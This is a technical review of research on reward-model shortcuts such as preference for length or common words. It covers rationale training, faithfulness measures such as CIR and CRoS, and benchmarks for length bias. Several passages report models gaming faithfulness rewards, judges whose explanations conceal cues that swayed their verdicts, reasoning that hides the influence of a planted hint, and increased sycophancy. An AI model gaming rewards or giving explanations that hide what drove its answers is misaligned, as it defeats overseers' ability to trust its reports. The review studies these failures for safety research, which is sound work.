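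It is unclear which of these results carries over to reward models. Larger models within a family usually benefited more from reasons, and current reward models are much larger than any of the models tested. But reward models also train on tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs, and the harm appeared mainly with larger training sets.

Ross and colleagues then shuffled the reasons, so that each example came with a reason written for a different example. These are the results for the larger BART model after training on 1,000 inference examples.

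| Training | Accuracy on all test examples | Accuracy on hard examples | Gap between easy and hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 84.6% | 73.8% | 14.7 points |
| Correct reasons | 85.7% | 75.9% | 12.7 points |
| Shuffled reasons | 84.0% | 71.3% | 18.9 points |

The benefit therefore came at least partly from the content of the reasons, not just from training on more text. The gaps are imprecise, though, because there were only 76 easy examples. HANS was an exception, since shuffled reasons raised the larger T5 model's accuracy by 3.0 points while correct ones lowered it by 1.1.

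The effect also depended on the kind of reason. On hard commonsense questions, reasons why the right answer is right raised the larger BART model's accuracy by 2.2 points, while reasons why the other answers are wrong lowered it by 3.7. Critiques that mostly list a rejected response's faults could also lower accuracy, although a GPT-2 model gained slightly from both kinds of reason.

The reasons against wrong answers were also longer, averaging 60 tokens compared with 29. Ross and colleagues tried to rule out length as the explanation by cutting the reasons off at 96 tokens, and accuracy still fell. But this control is weak, because a cut-off above the average length would leave most of the difference in place.

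### Rationales across 18 tasks

Larger models can also do worse with rationales. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 18 tasks, with 20,000 examples for each. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, which came before the answers, and the researchers kept only those that led to a correct answer. Compared with answer-only training, accuracy rose by more than 40 points on all four mathematics tasks but fell on 11 of the 18. Calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, improved on 12 tasks.

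To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the rationales in three tasks with meaningless tokens of about the same average length. Accuracy returned to roughly the level of answer-only training, so the drop came from the content of the rationales, not from the longer output.

They also examined 100 questions that only the answer-only model got right. The other model's reasoning was illogical in 57, missed the point in 18, and restated the question in 23. One news item reported that Sun Microsystems had postponed a user conference. The model focused on the company's decisions in its reasoning and classified the item as business news, but the correct label was science and technology. This looks like a shortcut written out in words, although the study did not measure reliance on shortcuts.

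Rationales helped most on tasks where answer-only training did badly. If the same holds for reward models, rationales should improve judgements of mathematical solutions more than judgements of tone.

### When the reason doesn't produce the verdict

The models in the 2022 study wrote their reasons after their answers, so a reason could not affect the answer it explained. Reasons could influence answers only through training, as in a scalar reward model whose language head learns to write critiques. When a model writes its reason first, the reason can affect the answer but may not.

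Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure this influence by cutting the reasoning short. They keep only the first $k$ of its $T$ tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer it originally gave. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

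where JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. Suppose a judge gives its verdict a probability of 0.9 after its full reasoning. If the probability was already 0.9 at the first token, CIR is 0, and the judge had made its choice before it wrote any reasons. If the probability stays at 0.5 until the last token, CIR is about 0.10 (using natural logarithms).

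The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 reasoning tasks with a reward for correct answers only. CIR fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. A threshold of 0.1 would be too strict for a judge choosing between two responses, because most of these tasks have many possible answers, which allows much higher CIR values. On tasks where the final reasoning was neither influential nor clear enough for another model to recover the answer, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. On the other tasks, reasoning gave an 18-point advantage.

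A judge could plausibly keep a length shortcut if picking the longer response already gets most of the reward, because it then has little need to use the reasons it writes. Methods such as Rationale Consistency and R-Align check whether those reasons match a reference, but not whether the verdict depends on them.

In the same study, training on rationales raised CIR across eight tasks where it had been near zero. The researchers first trained the model to imitate 64 reasoning traces from a stronger model, without the answers, and then applied reinforcement learning. This gave a CIR of about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the traces, and accuracy was also higher.

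Irrelevant labels can sway language-model judges even when the judges explain their choices. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, told six language models that one response dated from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the dates. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first response 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57% of its explanations, but its choices still shifted by 32 points. On creative writing, Qwen3-235B's choices shifted by 29 points, and only 5% of its explanations mentioned the dates.

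The experiment shows that a judge's failure to mention a cue is poor evidence that the judge ignores it. It doesn't show that rationale training fails, because these judges had no special training on rationales and the output format put the verdict before the reason.

### When the reason didn't move the labeller

The reasons people give may differ from the causes of their choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) looked for such differences in PRISM, a conversation dataset. Its 1,396 participants rated 29,347 responses, then rated how much each of seven qualities, such as factuality and helpfulness, had mattered when they chose their favourite.

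Among responses to the same prompt, length was more strongly linked to ratings than any other feature the researchers measured. A one-standard-deviation increase in length went with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.7 points for relevance to the prompt. But people's reasons were only weakly related to length (a standardised coefficient of 0.045), and much more closely related to how well they thought the response did on the quality in question (0.55).

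Participants also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. Someone could therefore prefer a response because it is long, but sincerely say they prefer it because it is informative. A reward model trained on that stated reason might then learn to treat length as a sign of informativeness.

There are reasons to doubt this interpretation. The survey did not list length among the possible reasons, so participants couldn't have chosen it. The median response was only 57 words long, and at that length extra words often add useful information. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in open-ended feedback on other conversations did give length less weight in their ratings. People seem to have some insight into how length affects them, and open-ended questions may capture it better than a fixed list of qualities.

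In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), fifty people chose between pairs of AI responses, and in 200 trials the researchers secretly swapped the choice before asking about it. Participants failed to detect 91% of the swaps. Some still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so their explanations weren't entirely made up afterwards. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that many choices were close. Labellers with a strong preference would probably notice a swap more often.

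### Rationales with shortcuts of their own

Even sincere and accurate rationales can teach a preference for length if too many of them give the same kind of reason. Chen and colleagues detected praise for detail in the written feedback of 32% of PRISM participants, and praise for brevity in that of 12%. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* warns that comparison training can produce a blanket preference for "high detail". Rationales could counter this preference by identifying the pairs in which detail mattered, but they will reinforce it if labellers praise detail by habit.

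A rationale's own length can also be a cue. In the synthetic-critiques study by Ye and colleagues, the reward model reads each response with a critique attached. If critiques of good responses tend to be longer, the reward head can use the critique's length instead of its content. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) suggests a way to check. People can judge a text better when they see more of it, so the researchers compared each rationale with the same number of randomly selected words. A reward model that did equally well with random words in place of the critiques wouldn't be using the reasons in them.

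Grading rationales can introduce a preference for shorter or longer ones. *CLARity* (2025) used a language model to grade the policy's reasoning as part of the reward. Using this grader throughout training, without the method's first stage, led the policy to write short, superficial reasoning, even for questions that needed substantial analysis. Li and colleagues evaluate critiques with an F1 score to avoid favoring longer ones. A judge that matches three of four human points scores 0.75 if it gives four reasons and 0.43 if it gives ten.

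Rationales can also reveal the label. If the writer of a critique knows which response won, the critique may just restate the verdict. A reward head trained on such critiques learns to copy the verdict, and learns little that would help it score responses correctly when a new critique is wrong.

### Making the verdict depend on the reason

One remedy is to train the model to be less confident when its rationale is missing or damaged. *PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) did this for multiple-choice questions. A frozen 20-billion-parameter model writes a rationale for each answer choice without knowing which is correct, so the rationale is less likely to reveal the label. A much smaller model then reads the question and the rationales and chooses an answer.

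The small model has two training losses. The first is the usual loss with intact rationales. For the second, the researchers either hide the rationales or replace 30% of their tokens with random ones, and soften the target to

$$Q' = (1-\epsilon)\,Q + \epsilon\, U.$$

Here $Q$ gives the correct answer a probability of 1, $U$ gives every answer the same probability, and $\epsilon$ sets how much confidence the model should lose.

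For a reward model, the second loss would weaken a length preference without removing it. In the dataset where the longer response wins 62 of 100 pairs, with the rationales hidden and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the target for the longer response falls from 62% to 59.6%, and the score advantage for length falls from 0.49 to 0.39. The first loss still rewards using length when the rationale is intact, so a network that can distinguish damaged rationales from intact ones could satisfy both losses and keep the shortcut.

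PINTO nevertheless improved accuracy, including on datasets it hadn't trained on.

| Training data → test data | No rationales | Rationales, usual loss only | PINTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA → same dataset | 58.7% | 59.5% | 61.7% |
| StrategyQA → same dataset | 58.1% | 57.1% | 60.9% |
| CommonsenseQA → OpenBookQA | 32.1% | 31.1% | 34.9% |
| CommonsenseQA → QASC | 39.2% | 40.0% | 42.3% |

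With rationales written for unrelated questions, accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by 2.6 points for PINTO and by 0.9 for the model trained with the usual loss alone. PINTO relied more on its rationales, but with irrelevant ones it still answered about 59% of questions correctly, the same as the model without rationales, so most of its accuracy came from the question and the answer options.

A second remedy is to reward reasoning directly for its influence on the answer. When Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues added CIR to the reward, the reasoning became more influential and more specific, with no loss of accuracy. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, got much worse results using CIR with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They also tested Early Answering, an older measure that cuts the reasoning short, and their own method, CRoS.

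| Reward | Accuracy on unseen tasks | Average reasoning length | Informative steps | Influential hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41.8% | 1,890 tokens | 52% | 18.8% |
| With Early Answering | 34.2% | 350 tokens | 41% | 4.8% |
| With CIR | 34.2% | 316 tokens | 31% | 10.7% |
| With CRoS | 46.8% | 1,762 tokens | 54% | 34.0% |

The researchers think the models gamed the two rewards based on cutting, which are high when removing text changes the answer or its probability. A model can score well on these by writing little of use and leaving its answer close to a guess, since a guess changes easily. A reward based on inserting mistakes had the side effect of making models check and correct themselves less often, so an inserted mistake was more likely to change the answer.

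CRoS instead shuffles the reasoning steps but keeps their content. Its score is the log-probability of the answer after the original reasoning, minus the average log-probability after shuffled versions, and only correct answers can receive the extra reward. The last column of the table covers cases where a planted hint changed the answer, and gives the share in which the reasoning disclosed the hint's influence. CRoS did best, but its reasoning still didn't disclose that influence in about two-thirds of these cases.

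Models trained with CRoS were the most likely of those tested to go along with a suggested answer, with a sycophancy score of 0.218 compared with 0.139 for ordinary training. They also refused unanswerable questions less often. The researchers think this may be unavoidable, because a model that relies on its reasoning will also follow bad information in it.

CRoS would be hard to apply to a judge. A good critique is often a list of separate points whose order shouldn't matter, such as "covers leap years" and "no padding", and CRoS would give such a list almost no credit. It also calculates its score with a frozen copy of the starting model, so it doesn't directly measure whether the model in training uses its own reasons.

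### Control arms for a rationale loss

An improvement after adding a rationale loss could come from the reasons given in the rationales, the extra language training or the extra computation. An experiment needs at least four versions of the reward model to separate these explanations.

| Arm | Training in addition to the comparisons |
|---|---|
| No rationale | None |
| Generic language loss | Predicting text without reasons, such as the chosen responses |
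| Shuffled rationales | Predicting rationales written for other pairs |
| Correct rationales | Predicting each pair's own rationale |

If the reward model reads or writes rationales when it scores a response, the experiment also needs an arm with meaningless tokens of the same length, like the one Zhu and colleagues used. Otherwise the rationale arm can use more computation per score than the arms it is compared with.

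All arms should start from the same base model and use the same comparisons, and the three with a language loss should train on the same number of extra tokens. The no-rationale arm needs extra updates on the comparisons to match their total computation. In the 2022 study, the models trained on reasons saw every example twice, once with the reason and once without, which gave them twice as many training inputs as the baseline. Each arm should also get the same amount of tuning. On one of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, the harm from rationales shrank from 9.2 points to 4.7 after a search for better training settings.

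The outcome to compare is reliance on the shortcut, here length, and not just accuracy.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Only correct rationales reduce reliance | The match between reasons and pairs matters |
| All three language losses reduce it equally | Extra language training is enough |
| Correct and shuffled rationales reduce it equally, and the generic loss does not | The general content or style of rationales matters, but not which pair they belong to |
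| Correct rationales give lower reliance than shuffled ones, but no lower than no rationales | Shuffled rationales do harm, and correct ones don't help |
| Correct rationales increase it | The rationales carry a shortcut, such as praise for detail |
| Accuracy rises but reliance stays the same | The model judges quality better and keeps its shortcut |

The no-rationale arm is essential because shuffled rationales can mislead the model. In the BART results above, correct rationales beat shuffled ones by 4.6 points on hard examples, but they beat having no rationales by less than half that.

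Shuffling rationales across the whole dataset removes a possible shortcut along with the useful content, because praise for detail no longer goes with longer responses. Researchers could add an arm that shuffles rationales separately among pairs in which the longer response won and pairs in which the shorter one won. This would keep the link between praise and length but break the link between each rationale and its pair's content.

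Published reward-model studies include some of these arms, but none discussed here seems to include all four. *RewardAnything* (2025) is a partial example, since its reward model judges responses against written principles rather than learning reasons for particular choices. Accuracy was 67.4% without the principles and 73.9% without written reasoning at test time, both well below the full model's accuracy.

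| Study | Arms included | Arm still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | No language loss; generic language loss | Rationales, correct and shuffled |
| Just and colleagues (DPO) | No rationales; shuffled; correct | Generic language loss |
| Zhang and colleagues | No critiques; annotators' notes; expanded notes | Generic language loss; shuffled critiques |
| Ye and colleagues (synthetic critiques) | No critiques; critiques from several models | Uninformative text of the same length |
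| Li and colleagues | Verdicts only; several ways of supervising reasons | Shuffled critiques |
| *RewardAnything* | No principles; no written reasoning | Irrelevant principles |

The generic language loss is the most important omission, because Yang and colleagues' reward model improved without any reasons at all.

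## How can reliance on length or token frequency be measured?

The most direct way to measure reliance on a cue is to change that cue alone and score the response again. Researchers can approximate this for length in several ways. Simpler measures can be badly misleading. For example, a reward model that picks the longest answer to every prompt can still have scores that don't correlate with length overall. Nobody seems to have published a test that isolates token frequency in full-length responses, but researchers could build one from existing materials. All these tests score a fixed set of responses, so they can't show what a policy would find by searching for high scores.

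### Correlation between length and reward

The easiest measure is the correlation between length and reward over a set of responses. The table gives invented scores for three responses to each of two prompts.

| Prompt | Words | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| How many days does February have? | 10 | 2.5 |
| | 20 | 4.0 |
| | 30 | 5.5 |
| Why do leap years exist? | 50 | 1.5 |
| | 60 | 3.0 |
| | 70 | 4.5 |

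Within each prompt, ten extra words always add 1.5 points, so the correlation between length and score is exactly 1. Across all six answers it is exactly 0, because the second prompt has longer answers but lower scores on average. Best-of-three selection would return the longest answer to each prompt.

A pooled correlation can also make a reward model look more reliant on length than it is. If the model gives higher scores to answers on difficult topics, and those answers are longer, the correlation will be positive even if length never affects the choice between two answers to the same prompt.

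Researchers should calculate the correlation between length and reward separately for each prompt, then average the signed values. Averaging absolute values would overstate the relationship, because small samples produce sizeable correlations by chance. If length and reward were unrelated, the absolute correlation would still average about 0.10 with 64 responses per prompt and 0.64 with three.

Even within prompts, the correlation between scores and length should not be zero when longer answers tend to be better. A perfect reward model would give 1 point each to the February answers A and D and 2 each to B and C, and these scores have a correlation of 0.33 with length. Removing that correlation would require a penalty of about 0.016 points per word, which would cut B's lead over A from 1 point to 0.91 even though B's extra words are useful.

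*One Bias After Another* aims for length to make no difference to the reward when correctness stays the same, and explicitly rejects overall length neutrality as a goal. On GSM8K, the paper's length probe reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.076 to 0.007, even though accuracy barely changed for most of the reward models.

### Pairs in which length and the label disagree

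Another test compares accuracy on preference pairs where the preferred response is longer with accuracy on pairs where it is shorter. A model that relies on length should do worse on the second group. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* reports both accuracies on RewardBench.

| Reward model | Preferred response longer | Preferred response shorter |
|---|---|---|
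| FsfairX | 95.1% | 77.9% |
| FsfairX with a fixed length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% |
| FsfairX with regression calibration | 93.5% | 86.0% |
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | 89.9% | 89.3% |
| INF (70 billion parameters) | 96.7% | 95.7% |

FsfairX appears to rely on length, while GRM and INF appear not to. But the same paper also tested all three on RM-Bench, where the right and wrong responses are more alike. There, GRM and INF were much less accurate when the wrong response had the more elaborate style than when the right one did. GRM's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 45.7%, and INF's fell from 92.8% to 52.4%.

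Several differences between the benchmarks could explain this. RM-Bench varies formatting as well as length, and its style differences can be very large. RewardBench often pairs a response from a strong model with one from a weak model, so the difference in quality may outweigh a bonus for length. A small gap between the two groups is therefore weak evidence that a reward model ignores length.

A large gap can also mislead, because the pairs in which the shorter response won might be harder to judge, or the labellers might have favoured length themselves. Results from small groups can mislead too. The paper also tested pairs in which the preferred response had fewer bold markers, and every result was either 66.67% or 100%, which suggests the group contained only a handful of pairs.

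### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024; not the Liu and colleagues who developed DynaCF) is a benchmark that controls both quality and style. It has about 1,300 prompts covering chat, safety, mathematics and code. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong response, so a reward model can't pick the right one by recognising which language model wrote it.

A wrong answer can differ from the right one by a single word. One right answer is that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong version replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The open reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. The wrong answer scored 4.66 when it included an extra clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics.

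Each response has concise, detailed and Markdown versions, so every prompt gives nine comparisons. In three of these, both responses have the same style, and accuracy on them is called Normal accuracy. In the other six, the Easy and Hard comparisons, one response is more elaborate than the other.

Most of the reward models tested in 2024 did no better than chance on the Hard pairs, but the best recent models do much better. In the table, the results for the first model come from Liu and colleagues, and those for BR-RM, a generative reward model, come from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026). The rest come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

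| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard | Style effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 | 0.66 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% | 38.1 | 0.66 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 21.8 | 0.44 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | 91.7% | 87.3% | 76.1% | 15.6 | 0.34 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 | 0.39 |
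| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 4.1 | 0.23 |

The last column corrects for the fact that accuracy can't exceed 100%. When a reward model judges content very well, a style bonus rarely changes the winner, so the gap between Easy and Hard shrinks even if the bonus stays the same. Suppose the score gap between right and wrong responses follows a normal distribution with an average of $d$ standard deviations, and a more elaborate style adds $b$. Easy accuracy is then $\Phi(d+b)$ and Hard accuracy is $\Phi(d-b)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so

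$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(\text{Easy}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{Hard})\big].$$

This model is rough, but it predicts the Normal accuracies in the table to within about three points. It suggests that the newer reward models rely less on style, but that the raw gap exaggerates the improvement. Between the first model and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the gap fell by 75% and the style effect by about 40%. BR-RM has a larger gap than the Skywork model but a slightly smaller style effect.

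Skywork-Reward-V2 attributes the results to its training data, 26 million preference pairs selected with help from human annotators and language models. The 40M version adds pairs that the selection process rejected, with their labels reversed.

*Skill-RM* (2026) reports an overall accuracy of 91.5% for its method with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, just below the 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. But overall accuracy can hide even a complete reversal of the style preference, as happened with the inference-time intervention paper's corrections to FsfairX.

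| Correction to FsfairX | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Regression calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

After regression calibration, the model did much better when the right response was the plainer one, so it had gone from favouring elaborate responses to penalising them. A successful correction should lower Easy accuracy somewhat, although the paper treats any fall as a drawback. A model that ignored style would lose its advantage on Easy pairs, and all three accuracies would be similar. Easy accuracy below Hard accuracy indicates overcorrection.

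In RM-Bench's chat section, the right responses average 40 tokens in the concise style and 351 in the detailed one. The concise versions must leave out some content, so a preference for the detailed ones may be partly justified rather than a length bias. Researchers can partly separate the effects of length and Markdown by comparing pairs of styles. Concise and detailed plain text differ in length, but neither uses Markdown. Comparing detailed plain text with its Markdown version should hold length constant, but in mathematics the Markdown responses average 720 tokens and the plain ones 500.

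The benchmark also loses value as an independent test once developers use it to guide training. *Patterning in Practice* estimates how each training pair affects a reward model's RM-Bench losses, then gives more weight to pairs that should improve Hard performance and worsen Easy performance. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model gained 14.2 points on Hard pairs and lost 14.0 on Easy ones, so reweighting ordinary preference data can shift a model's response to style. But because the weights were chosen using RM-Bench, researchers would need a different test to show that the shift carries over to other data.

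The same model's results can differ sharply between datasets. On RM-Bench, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B does better when the right response is more elaborate. On the school mathematics problems in *One Bias After Another*, it is less likely to choose a correct solution when that solution is wordy. The model may favour Markdown but not length, or penalise length only in mathematics, so no single figure describes its reliance on length.

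### Changing the length of a response

A more direct test changes the length of a response and scores both versions. Researchers can report the average change in reward, or the flip rate, which is the share of pairs in which the winner changes:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(m_i) \neq \operatorname{sign}(m_i')\big].$$

Here $m_i$ is the score gap in pair $i$ before the edit, and $m_i'$ is the gap after it.

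These measures can give different impressions of the same model. With a bonus of 0.05 points per word, B scores 2.50, D scores 2.15 and A scores 1.20. Adding 21 words of padding to D raises its score to 3.20, which is enough to beat B. The same padding raises A only to 2.25, so B still wins. The model relies equally on length in both cases, but only one verdict flips. A flip rate therefore depends on how close the pairs were to begin with, and comparing flip rates from different datasets can mislead. (DynaCF's sensitivity score combines the size of the change with the flips.)

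If an edit flips a reward model's preference, the model isn't always wrong, since the edit may have made the response better or worse. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) addresses this by also asking people to compare the edited and original responses. Its "skew rate" is how often the reward model prefers the version with more of a feature, such as length or jargon. Its "miscalibration rate" is how often the model disagrees with the human majority.

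Both the skew rate and the miscalibration rate are necessary because people and the model can have the same skew rate and still disagree on individual pairs. If each prefers the longer version in 60 of 100 pairs, they could disagree on up to 80 of them. A low miscalibration rate shows only that the model agrees with people, who may also favour length.

### Rewriting twice

Researchers usually have a language model edit the answers, and it rarely changes only one thing. A model asked to shorten an answer may drop a fact, correct the spelling or adopt a friendlier tone. Srivastava and colleagues note that making an answer clearer can also change its length.

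*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reduces this problem by rewriting each response twice. To measure the effect of length, it has GPT-4o shorten a long response, then lengthen the result. It compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original. If GPT-4o always corrects typos, neither rewrite will contain any, so the corrections won't affect the comparison.

Write $y_S$ for the shortened version of a long response and $y_{SL}$ for the version lengthened again. For a short response, $y_L$ is the lengthened version and $y_{LS}$ is the version shortened again. The estimated effect of length is the average of

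$$r(x, y_{SL}) - r(x, y_S) \ \text{ for long originals}, \qquad r(x, y_L) - r(x, y_{LS}) \ \text{ for short originals}.$$

Reber and colleagues tested the method on an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with one. One such review, beginning "It wsa great", had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. The second rewrite started with a vowel again but kept the corrected spelling, and its reward was also −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct estimate of zero.

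As the researchers added more typos, both the simple comparison of average rewards and the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. In another test, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and varied how often positive reviews were long. Length should have almost no effect on such a classifier, and the double-rewrite estimate again stayed near zero.

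For real reward models, the double-rewrite estimates of the effect of length were much smaller than those from simple comparisons. The researchers conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of poor measurement. The paper prints eight randomly chosen answers to general-knowledge questions, with their rewards. In these examples, the average effect of length is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how much the second rewrite can matter.

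The method provably gives correct estimates on average if the rewriter's unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the attribute.

The first assumption is doubtful for length. Language models often add information when they lengthen an answer and remove some when they shorten it. If GPT-4o lengthened B by explaining why leap years exist, then shortened the result back to B, the measured effect would include the value of the explanation. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting instruction determines what the test measures. Telling the model to add words without adding information would bring the test closer to measuring reliance on length, but someone would still have to check the rewrites.

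Reber and colleagues also recommend considering the average effect separately for long and short originals, because a reward model might penalise cuts to a long answer without rewarding additions to a short one. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them about $60.

### Changing the wording

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests how well reward models cope with changes that should not affect the ranking of two responses. It applies 28 transformations to pairs from RewardBench and mainly measures how far ranking accuracy falls. Some transformations follow fixed templates, such as putting spaces around punctuation. Others imitate natural variation, such as paraphrases, typos and translation into Spanish and back. The rest target a particular subject, for example by renaming the variables in code.

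These are the results for a reward model that the researchers trained in the standard way.

| RewardBench category | Original accuracy | Accuracy after transformation | Fall for paraphrases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 points |

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the final answer is always in a LaTeX box in the correct solution and under an "# Answer" heading in the incorrect one, so a reward model can choose correctly by format alone. When one transformation swapped the formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. Transformations also changed how reward models ranked, and the scalar model with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28.

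The researchers also trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. This roughly halved the average fall in Chat Hard accuracy from the original pairs to the transformed pairs, from 16.6 points to 8.7. Accuracy on the transformed pairs rose from 54.1% to 57.7%, but accuracy on the original pairs fell from 70.6% to 66.4%.

Most of these changes apply to both responses, so they are a poor test of reliance on length. If a reward model gives a bonus of 0.05 points per word, adding 20 words to both responses raises each score by 1 point and leaves the ranking the same. The fall in accuracy can also understate how often verdicts change. If paraphrasing makes ten right verdicts wrong and ten wrong verdicts right, accuracy stays the same even though 20 verdicts have changed. Paraphrases are also a poor test of reliance on token frequency, because they change sentence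 structure and tone as well as vocabulary.

### Reading length from the hidden state

Researchers can also test whether a probe can predict length from the internal state that feeds the reward head. If it can, the state contains information about length, but the reward head may not use it.

In the earlier example, the state contains the number of correct facts and the number of words, so it is $(2, 10)$ for B and $(2, 31)$ for C. A probe can read length perfectly from this state whether the reward head counts facts or words, but the reward relies on length only if the head counts words.

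Removing the length direction, as in *One Bias After Another*, distinguishes the fact counter from the word counter. Here, this means setting the second number to zero, which leaves the fact counter's scores unchanged but makes the word counter give every answer the same score.

But this depends on finding the right direction. Suppose researchers estimate it from answers A and B, whose states are $(1, 4)$ and $(2, 10)$. The difference is $(1, 6)$, which mixes fact count with word count. Removing this direction changes the fact counter's scores from the correct 1 and 2 to 0.32 for both answers. The change would look like evidence of reliance on length, but it happened because the removal erased information about content. Researchers therefore need to estimate the direction from examples with the same content at different lengths.

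Results are also hard to interpret when an attempt to remove a cue's influence barely changes accuracy. The inference-time intervention paper found the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with length and four other cues, then fixed them at their median values. For FsfairX, accuracy went from 77.9% to 78.0% on RewardBench pairs with a shorter preferred response, and from 49.8% to 49.0% on RM-Bench's Hard pairs. Either those neurons had little influence on the reward, or other neurons carried the same information. The method changed only about 1,900 neurons in FsfairX, compared with about 21,000 in GRM, where Hard accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6%.

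Removing a direction is most informative when combined with counterfactual pairs. If the scores of a response and its padded version differ by 1.05 points before removal and by almost nothing afterwards, the removed direction probably accounted for most of the effect of length. Removing a random direction of the same size would show whether any disturbance has a similar effect.

### A proposed test for token frequency

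A test of reliance on token frequency should replace words in full responses with more common or rarer synonyms. No published study of reward models seems to have done this, though some parts of the method exist, so the four steps below are a proposal.

1. **Collect word pairs.** *Swords* (2021) is a collection of words in context, with an average of 4.1 acceptable substitutes for each. It groups possible substitutes by Zipf frequency, a logarithmic scale on which one unit is a tenfold difference. Words above 4.5 count as common and those at 3.5 or below as uncommon, so a pair with one word from each group differs at least tenfold.
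2. **Match everything else.** People would check that both words have the same meaning and tone in the sentence. "Buy" and "purchase" would fail because "purchase" is more formal. Both words must also have the same number of tokens in the reward model's tokenizer. The frequency difference should hold in more than one collection of text, since "couch" is more common than "sofa" in American English but less common in British English.
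3. **Build two versions of each response.** One would contain, say, five common words and the other their rarer synonyms. Half the original responses should contain the common words and half the rare ones, so that the effect of editing doesn't always favour the same side.
4. **Score both versions.** If $D_i$ is the reward of the common version of response $i$ minus that of the rare version, and $F_i$ is the total difference in Zipf frequency, the estimated effect is

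$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_i D_i F_i}{\sum_i F_i^2}.$$

If five word swaps, each replacing a word with one ten times as frequent, together raise the reward by 0.2 points, then $\hat\beta$ is 0.04 points for each tenfold increase in one word's frequency.

Some swaps between equally common words should serve as a control, because almost any change of wording will move the score a little. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) sorted test items by relative frequency and discarded the closest third as roughly equal. Here, swaps between roughly equal words would be kept to show how large the random changes are. If those changes had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, about 280 responses would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.05 points at the usual 5% significance level.

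A reward model might also score the rare version lower because it processes rare words less accurately. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) finds that language models' performance drops sharply from frequent to rare words. Including both correct and incorrect responses would help separate this explanation from reliance on token frequency, as these invented scores show.

| Explanation | Correct, common words | Correct, rare words | Incorrect, common words | Incorrect, rare words |
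|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for common words | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Poor understanding of rare words | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

A frequency bonus lowers the scores of both rare-token versions by the same amount, so the gap between correct and incorrect stays at 1 point. Poor understanding shrinks the gap to 0.2 because the model is worse at telling the responses apart. A test that used only correct responses could not distinguish a frequency bonus from poor understanding.

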